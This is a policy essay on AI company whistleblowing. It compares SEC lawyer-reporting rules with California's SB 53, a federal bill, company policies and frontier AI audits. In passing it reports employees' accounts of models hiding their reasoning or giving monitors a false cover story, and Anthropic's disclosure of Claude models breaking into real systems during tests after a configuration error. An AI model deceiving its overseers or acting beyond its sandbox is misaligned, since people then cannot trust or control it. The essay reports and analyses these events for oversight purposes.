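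OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That same week, it cancelled the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. An outsider could take the resignation as evidence that OpenAI was careless, or the cancellation as evidence that its checks were working, but neither event is conclusive.

Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that one wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The suspicion is that people develop moral objections only once they no longer need the salary. That seems unfair as a general rule, but the demand is reasonable, and a standard departure form could ask for this information.

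Other staff have spoken without leaving or giving their names. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

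OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. With so many sources, the warnings are hard to dismiss as one employee's grievance. But readers can't tell which model or test result each source had in mind, or whether anyone had taken the same evidence to the directors.

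### The agreements that kept leavers quiet

People can resign noisily only if they are free to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke it, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than a year's salary. Kokotajlo left without signing and expected to lose his equity.

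Terms like these make silence misleading. An outsider who saw a safety researcher leave without comment might have concluded that the researcher was content or had found a better job. A researcher who had signed the terms could not even say "I am not allowed to discuss this", which would itself have been a small noisy withdrawal.

After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been there. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. The threat had presumably worked without being carried out, since people had to decide whether to sign before they could know whether OpenAI would act on it.

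A legal duty to notify a regulator would have helped these employees. Courts do not generally enforce a private promise to break the law, so a departing employee could have notified the regulator whatever the agreement said. A duty only to resign, without notifying anyone, would have been almost useless at a company with such terms.

### How these exits differ from a formal withdrawal

The SEC's proposals fixed the order of events, because a lawyer had to report up before leaving. Someone reading a resignation essay usually doesn't know whether the author ever took the evidence to the board. The audience, deadline and next step also differ:

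| | November 2002 proposal | January 2003 alternative | Public resignation from an AI company | Anonymous warning to a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The SEC | The company, then the public | Anyone who reads the letter or essay | Anyone who reads the article |
| Form | Short written notice, plus any statements the lawyer disowns | Public form that the company writes | Whatever the author chooses to write | Whatever the reporter can confirm and print |
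| Deadline | One business day after an outside lawyer withdraws | Two business days after the company receives the lawyer's notice | None | None |
| Who must act next | The chief legal officer must warn any replacement; the SEC may investigate | The company must publish; the chief legal officer must warn any replacement | Nobody | Nobody |

Even the November proposal did not oblige the SEC to investigate. But the notice would have gone to an agency that could demand documents, and staff there would have known what it meant. Robinson's essay reached far more people, few of whom could do anything about the monitoring failure.

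In the case of the missing test result, the November proposal would treat the evaluator like an in-house lawyer. The evaluator would keep the job and would have to tell a regulator by Thursday 15 April, the day of the launch, that they intended to disown the words "no meaningful help". Under the January alternative, the evaluator would stop work on the release and write to the company. If the letter arrived on Wednesday, the company would have until Friday 16 April to publish it. Neither version would stop the launch unless the regulator could act within hours or the directors changed their minds to avoid embarrassment.

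Another limit is that staff can disown a document only if one exists. The people who spoke to Mills were worried about unreleased models that the companies might use only internally. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A rule modelled on the SEC's would miss much of that danger unless safety staff could also withdraw their approval from internal tests and decisions.

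### Losing the careful people

Requiring safety staff to resign would remove the people most willing to object. If everyone who thought the internal models too dangerous had to leave, only people who thought them safe would remain. Those who left would lose access to the models and could no longer argue for another test or refuse to sign off on a bad one. Their replacements would probably be less experienced and might be chosen partly because they seemed less likely to cause trouble.

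A rule requiring staff to resign can be useful before anyone leaves. If a company knows that an evaluator must resign next week unless it runs a test, it has a reason to run the test this week, and the threat is believable because the evaluator has no choice. This works best when the evaluator is hard to replace and the launch can't proceed without one. But the law doesn't require a safety researcher to sign off on a launch, so a company can often lose the evaluator and keep its schedule.

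The SEC's treatment of in-house lawyers suggests a better arrangement for employees, who could stop work on the disputed release and disown the statement without resigning. The duty to warn replacements would also be worth copying, because a new head of testing who learns that the last one left over a particular result would know to check that result first.

Money is another reason to treat employees differently. A law firm that drops a client loses one of many sources of income. An employee who resigns loses a salary and any unvested shares, and may lose the right to stay in the country if their visa depends on the job. Junior staff, who often run the tests, would suffer most because they have had less time to save.

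A duty to resign might also make employees less willing to recognize an inadequate response from the company. The duty would arise only when the employee judged the response inadequate, so an evaluator who needed the salary would have a strong reason to find it good enough. Lawyers at outside firms face some of this pressure when the client is large, but they usually keep their jobs after dropping a client. A company could reduce the pressure by giving leavers a year's salary and letting them keep their shares, though some people would then wonder whether the evaluator had left for the money. A duty to report outside the company, without a duty to resign, avoids most of this difficulty but leaves the evaluator working for managers who know about the report.

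### What a notice could give away

A detailed account of a failed safeguard could help someone attack it. An employee writing for a magazine has to decide alone which details are safe to publish, because there is no regulator to ask and the company may prefer to call all of them secret. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson left, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, so employees have reason to fear getting this wrong.

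The SEC's formula largely avoids the problem because it reveals almost nothing. In an AI version, the employee could privately give a regulator only the model's name, the sentence the employee disowns and the date of the report to the directors. Investigators with security clearance could then see the test results at the company. A public notice could be even shorter, though an attacker could learn which model to try first even from "our head of biological testing has withdrawn from this release."

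The less detail a notice gives, the more it depends on someone who can follow it up. The SEC had lawyers and accountants who could read a disputed filing and recognise what was wrong. A regulator receiving the evaluator's notice on launch day would need people who could review two trials of a biological procedure and fairly quickly decide whether the filter was good enough to justify leaving out the first trial.

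## The case for protecting staff who speak without compelling them

Both kinds of duty would prescribe what the evaluator must do. Many people who have worked at AI companies would rather the law let the evaluator decide whether to speak, and only forbid the company to punish anyone who does. California has enacted a version of this protection, and members of Congress have proposed a broader one.

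### What the staff asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, an appeal to AI companies. Of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name and the four from OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let employees complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they focus on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

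They asked companies for four commitments:

- Never to use an agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, or to take vested pay from people who criticise it.
- To set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- To let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
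- Not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last of these goes much further than American law. The signatories accepted one limit on it: once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try that first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, also distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions.

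Under the letter's approach, employees raise concerns inside the company first and go outside only if that fails. This is close to what the SEC proposed for lawyers in 2002, but the letter would not require employees to speak up.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, make a similar argument for legislation in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They point out that the only people able to recognise a new model's dangers are often the people who built it, and that fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. A ban on retaliation also places little burden on companies, since they need only refrain from punishing people, and it does not delay a launch or prescribe any safety practice. Even in securities trading, which regulators understand far better than AI, the SEC has relied on insiders and has paid more than 444 of them over $2.2 billion since 2012.

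The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit, founded in Berlin, that supports AI company insiders. Its best-practice guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), cites figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures are encouraging, but fraud is already illegal and usually leaves records. An employee who thinks a model might help someone build a weapon has to convince people of the danger before anything has happened.

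These advocates mostly do not discuss a duty to report, and none of this is an argument against one. The best reason to leave the choice to employees is probably that they face the consequences of speaking and often have to judge uncertain evidence. A ban on retaliation also has wider political support than most AI regulation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the idea has been less controversial than one might expect, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation. Anthropic supported California's law, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

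### Who can report what under SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Some of its provisions apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and counted only OpenAI as large.

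The strongest protection goes to a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), these incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss,
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised,
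- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Someone who tests models for biological misuse is clearly a covered employee. Other cases are harder, such as LawAI's example of an information security worker, who is in some sense responsible for the risk that someone steals the weights. A court may have to decide how broadly to read the definition, which could cover anything from part of the safety team to a substantial share of a company's staff.

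SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover outside evaluation organisations or contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack models and look for weaknesses. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, complain that legislators cut the protections for evaluation organisations at the last minute, so a developer can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator or even the developer's own board. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

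A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Violations include a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and a large developer's failure to follow its safety framework. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a danger or violation.

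LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025) recommended a lower bar, modeled on the law for federal employees, which protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even if the danger is not catastrophic.

The report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or foreign regulators. The attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

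Staff outside the safety team have a narrower right under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, which can now include a violation of SB 53. A marketing employee who knew that a published safety document was false could therefore report it safely, at least in theory. But the section would not protect that employee for reporting a dangerous model if no one had broken a law.

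### The anonymous channel and the penalties

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them each year.

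LawAI found some weaknesses in this channel. An employee may use it in good faith, but the ban on retaliation covers only those with reasonable cause for their concern. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the law intends and have no claim under that ban if the company identified and fired them. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them. It also does not define what makes the process "reasonable", so a company could presumably let its own legal department run it.

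An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee has to show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. This is much easier for the employee than proving why a manager made a decision. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The judge can also make the company pay the lawyers' fees of an employee who wins.

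Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They apply to large developers that make false statements, fail to publish required documents, fail to report incidents or violate their own safety frameworks. They do not cover retaliation, for which the state can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes, so any real deterrent has to come from employees' lawsuits.

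### SB 53 and Part 205 compared

SB 53 shares several features with Part 205, the rule for lawyers. Both give information a route to the directors, require someone to tell the reporter what the company has done, and provide a way around an executive who may be part of the problem. SB 53 goes further in one respect, because the directors of a large developer must see every report made through the channel. Under Part 205, directors may never hear of a report that the chief legal officer has answered properly.

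However, no covered employee has to report anything. The notice to staff must describe their "rights and responsibilities", but the whistleblower section gives them no responsibilities. Nor does anyone have to judge whether the company's answer is good enough, as a lawyer must when deciding whether to take a report to the board.

Reporting under SB 53 is also slow. Suppose the evaluator who noticed the missing trial result on 5 April 2027 uses the anonymous channel that day. The first update is due in early May, about three weeks after the launch. If the company reports to its directors at the end of each quarter, they might not see the complaint until 30 June. Under the illustrative duty, they would receive it before the launch.

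The evaluator could contact the attorney general on 5 April instead, and SB 53 would protect that choice if the evaluator had reasonable cause to think the system card was materially misleading about a catastrophic risk. A lawyer under Part 205 normally has to report inside the company first. But anonymity would give the evaluator little protection in either case, because few people know about the first trial, including the person who ran it.

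### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with the authority to act.

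Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, could take the case to a federal jury. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

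Bullock and Arnold illustrate the need for protection with a hypothetical company that discovers its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. In 2025 it was unclear whether this was illegal, so an employee fired for telling the government might have had no remedy. SB 53 has since closed part of that gap in California by prohibiting large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

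AIWI wants Congress to amend and pass the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. In the case of the missing trial, the company would point to its filter, and the evaluator's protection could depend on whether a court thought the filter was good enough.

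The bill also protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, although most American AI safety law comes from the states. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to reports of state violations and to the staff of outside evaluation organisations. They would also fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

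They also want the bill to mention equity. Engineers at Anthropic have median pay of about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures in Ganz and Koch, and 44–57% of it is equity. If a court counted only cash as back pay, doubling a year's back pay would roughly replace that year's full pay and leave little or nothing extra.

AIWI seems undecided about whether to protect public disclosure. Its guide recommends against doing so in the United States because no American precedent exists. Its analysis of the bill came out the same month, and two of its four authors also wrote the guide. The analysis recommends protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

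Congress had not passed the bill by 20 August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tech Policy Press called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections.

### Europe's version

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive can also protect people who go public, for instance when the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a secure channel for reports about AI companies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Protection for people who report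 breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

Some American staff may prefer to report to the AI Office if they doubt that anyone in their own government would understand them. This would be risky, because SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the authorities to which a covered employee can safely report, and a European law may be of little use against an employer in San Francisco.

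### What a stock market listing adds

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, fraud on shareholders or a breach of an SEC rule. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. By its wording, it applies to companies that have registered securities or must file regular reports with the SEC, so a company that has filed only a confidential draft registration statement is not covered.

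The head of testing who knew that a company had run six of its ten biological-misuse tests would be much better protected if the company were publicly listed. If it told investors that it runs all ten, section 806 would probably protect the head of testing for correcting that claim. The section would not protect a complaint that the model was too dangerous to release if the company had made no false statement to investors.

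Section 806 took some time to reach everyone it was meant for. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010, which matters for staff at companies like Google DeepMind. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the section also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

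The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added double back pay and the SEC's rewards, which range from 10% to 30% of what the agency collects in larger cases. But the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Section 806 alone protects an employee who reports only within the company. Dodd-Frank therefore gives staff a reason to report outside the company early, the opposite of what Part 205 requires of lawyers.

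SEC Rule 21F-17, made under the same Act, forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement, or any other means, to obstruct a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent staff from talking to them.

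These laws give different answers for different people:

| Who speaks, and about what | SB 53 | Federal bill | Section 806 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher reports a danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No |
| Engineer outside the safety team reports the same danger | Probably not | Yes, on the same condition | No |
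| Contractor reports that the company misled investors about safety tests | No | Yes, if it broke federal law | Probably |
| Employee of an outside evaluation organisation reports a danger to a regulator | No | Doubtful | No |
| Anyone tells a journalist | No | No | No |

### The companies' own policies

Most safety staff who have a concern will probably start with their employer's own reporting channel. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and for more than a year it was the only major AI company that had published one. Transformer found that the policy was general and offered few specific guarantees. The policy also routed concerns through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit.

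Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that its whistleblowing policy was private but that it expected to share more soon. Anthropic was about to publish the policy in December 2025. OpenAI then revised its own policy, which The Information described as outdoing Anthropic. AIWI had hoped for this kind of competition when it began asking companies to publish their policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

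Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff come under Google's code of conduct, which describes several ways to raise concerns and promises no retaliation. The code also covers Google's extended workforce, so its written terms protect some people whom SB 53 leaves out. xAI said it keeps its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). The Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. Meta did not respond when Transformer asked whether it would publish a policy.

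The published promises have large gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it scored zero for a formal right to appeal an investigation's result to the board or an independent body. All eight also got zero for measuring how well their systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often people suffer retaliation. Some of these zeros may reflect secrecy rather than a missing procedure, and the scores predate the latest policies from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIWI's later comparison, *AI labs' internal channels*, found that the public channels of seven labs differ widely in what they cover, how well they protect people and how independent the reviewers are.

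### Whether staff trust these channels

Very little is known about how staff at frontier labs expect their concerns to be received. AIWI surveyed employees of these labs, and Ganz and Koch report that every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people answered, so this could be a few dozen people or only a handful. The question was also about the government, not the company.

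In a newer and more relevant survey, developed with Coventry University, AIWI asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta which channels exist, how their company evaluates concerns and what keeps people from speaking. AIWI intends to publish a report but will not rank the companies. Taking part is voluntary, and respondents can leave out their employer's name. The results may therefore show what deters staff without showing which companies have a channel that works.

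### Why a right might not be enough

Those who favour a duty can accept all these protections and still object that they mostly help people who were already close to speaking. An employee with a right to report has to weigh their career against a danger that may never materialise, while a colleague who saw the same test result and kept quiet risks nothing. The people who speak will therefore tend to be unusually brave, or rich enough to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which most people would have signed.

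Ganz and Koch make much the same complaint about SB 53, although they support whistleblower protection. They think the reporting of catastrophic risks "should not depend on charity and individuals choosing to risk losing their jobs". They want California to require more detailed risk assessments from the companies, so that employees have fewer dangers left to reveal. They do not want to compel employees to report.

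Another objection is that nobody can tell why a voluntary reporting channel is empty. If a company's directors receive no reports for a year, the staff may have seen nothing alarming, or they may not trust the channel or know that it exists. Under a duty to report, an empty channel would be stronger evidence that staff had seen nothing alarming, because anyone who had seen something and kept quiet would have broken a rule. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. That will give some idea of how many people contact the state, but not of how many use the companies' own channels.

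Those who prefer a right to report over a duty can fairly argue that a duty would bring many weak reports from people protecting themselves. But protecting staff who report may have the same effect even without a duty, as it did in a laboratory game run by Mechtenberg and colleagues.

The better argument for protection without a duty concerns employees who would risk too much by speaking. An evaluator whose work visa depends on the company may have to leave the country soon after losing the job, possibly before a court hears the case. That evaluator could stay silent under a right to report, but not under a duty alone. AIWI's guide suggests letting such employees stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has a similar provision.

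## The case for placing the duty on companies and outside auditors

The fourth position is that the company should have to report bad test results and an independent body should check its reports, because a regulator should not have to rely on an evaluator who could lose a visa by speaking up. Section 10A already works roughly this way for financial statements, since the duty to write to the SEC falls on the accounting firm rather than on any one accountant.

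A company has lawyers to work out what it must disclose, and fining it for failing to disclose it does not end anyone's career. Outside audits also take place whether or not anyone inside the company is worried. They let an employee reveal that the team ran only six of its ten tests by answering a routine question, whereas volunteering this to a director would mean accusing a manager.

### What companies must already report

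California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the office summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of the unreleased models that worried the employees who spoke to Mills, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

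New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. There is no such federal statute, but the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

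A company can report only the incidents it knows about. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

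SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of the four cases, because its definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury. If it had, the 15-day deadline for the January case would have started only in August, because it runs from discovery. Such a deadline gives a company little reason to look hard for problems, and someone inside still has to notice them and tell whoever files the reports.

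Incident reporting would not help with the missing trial result either. Nobody has been hurt and no model has escaped, so the company has no incident to report. The misleading system card may break SB 53's ban on false statements, but the state could enforce that ban only if it learned about the trial the card leaves out.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York ask large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing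 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". Under the Illinois law, large developers will have to show that their procedures are "actually operating as intended" (Cooley, 2026).

Illinois's rules on auditor independence borrow from accounting. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the bill, then still before the legislature, barred any financial interest between auditor and developer except the fee, which could not depend on the result. Under the final law, auditors are screened for conflicts of interest and must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

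The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Wilson Sonsini notes that this includes unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. An auditor could therefore compare the public system card with the full one. But if the first trial appears in neither version, the auditor has to know to ask for it.

The law requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have had such standards for decades, but nobody has yet settled what a generally accepted audit of a biological-misuse test would involve. The first auditors will therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as an adequate audit.

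Illinois differs most from Section 10A in how it handles the auditor's findings. The developer publishes a version of the report and must keep the unredacted one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law therefore appears to lack the last step of Section 10A, in which the auditor's conclusions go to the regulator if the company fails to act. If an Illinois auditor reported that a developer had skipped tests, the state might have to rely on whatever the developer left in the public copy. Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws indicates that Illinois and New York also expressly bar private lawsuits to enforce their laws.

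The timing of audits is another weakness. In the invented case, the model launches on 15 April 2027, more than eight months before the audit requirement begins. Even in later years, an annual audit would often examine a release decision only after millions of people had used the model.

### Licensed verifiers and government evaluators

Bills in Congress would give the government a more direct role in checking AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, developers would report critical safety incidents to an under secretary at the Commerce Department. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million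 per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

The same version split the checking between two outsiders. A licensed *independent verification organisation* would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would certify whether each large developer was following its own framework, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. In the case of the missing trial, the auditor would check whether the framework required the company to publish the first result, and the verifier would judge whether a framework that relies so heavily on one filter is adequate.

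Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, favours having verifiers compete to improve their methods, with the government able to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails. The risk of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to be careful. But verifiers would also compete for customers, and a developer might prefer one that asks fewer questions. Revoking a licence after a disaster would come too late to prevent it, so the system's success would depend heavily on whether the regulator rechecked some of the verifiers' work before anything went wrong.

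Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. It still relies on verification organisations, as does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

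Government evaluators would remove most of the difficulty over reporting out, because the regulator's own staff would already be inside the company. They would not depend on the company for fees, and they could see classified information about weapons that a private auditor could not. But the government would have to recruit them from a small pool of experts whom the companies also want. Most of the draft's measures would also not apply for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might start in the summer of 2028.

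None of these three bills would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside them. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A ban like that could have stopped the Illinois audits in their first years.

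### The auditors due by 31 December

Voluntary outside audits may begin sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This arrangement closely resembles the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for accounts, but Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government had announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

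In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The White House's wording is also a little worrying. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is the company's own job, and an auditor who does it will later have to judge its own work. To prevent the same problem in accounting, the SEC's rules bar a firm from auditing books it kept for a client.

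Two weeks before the accord, a coalition organised around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits. It told them that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord itself says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

### Auditing the company as well as its models

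A test of one model shows little about whether the company would have acted on a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It grades audits by *AI Assurance Levels*, which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The grades would help readers judge how thorough an audit was, because "independently audited" could otherwise describe a week with a few documents or a year inside the company.

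Outside auditors visit only periodically, so someone has to keep checking between visits. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should adopt internal audit, a standard part of corporate governance. Internal auditors are employees, but they are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. They check whether the people who test models and manage risks are doing so effectively, but do not test models themselves.

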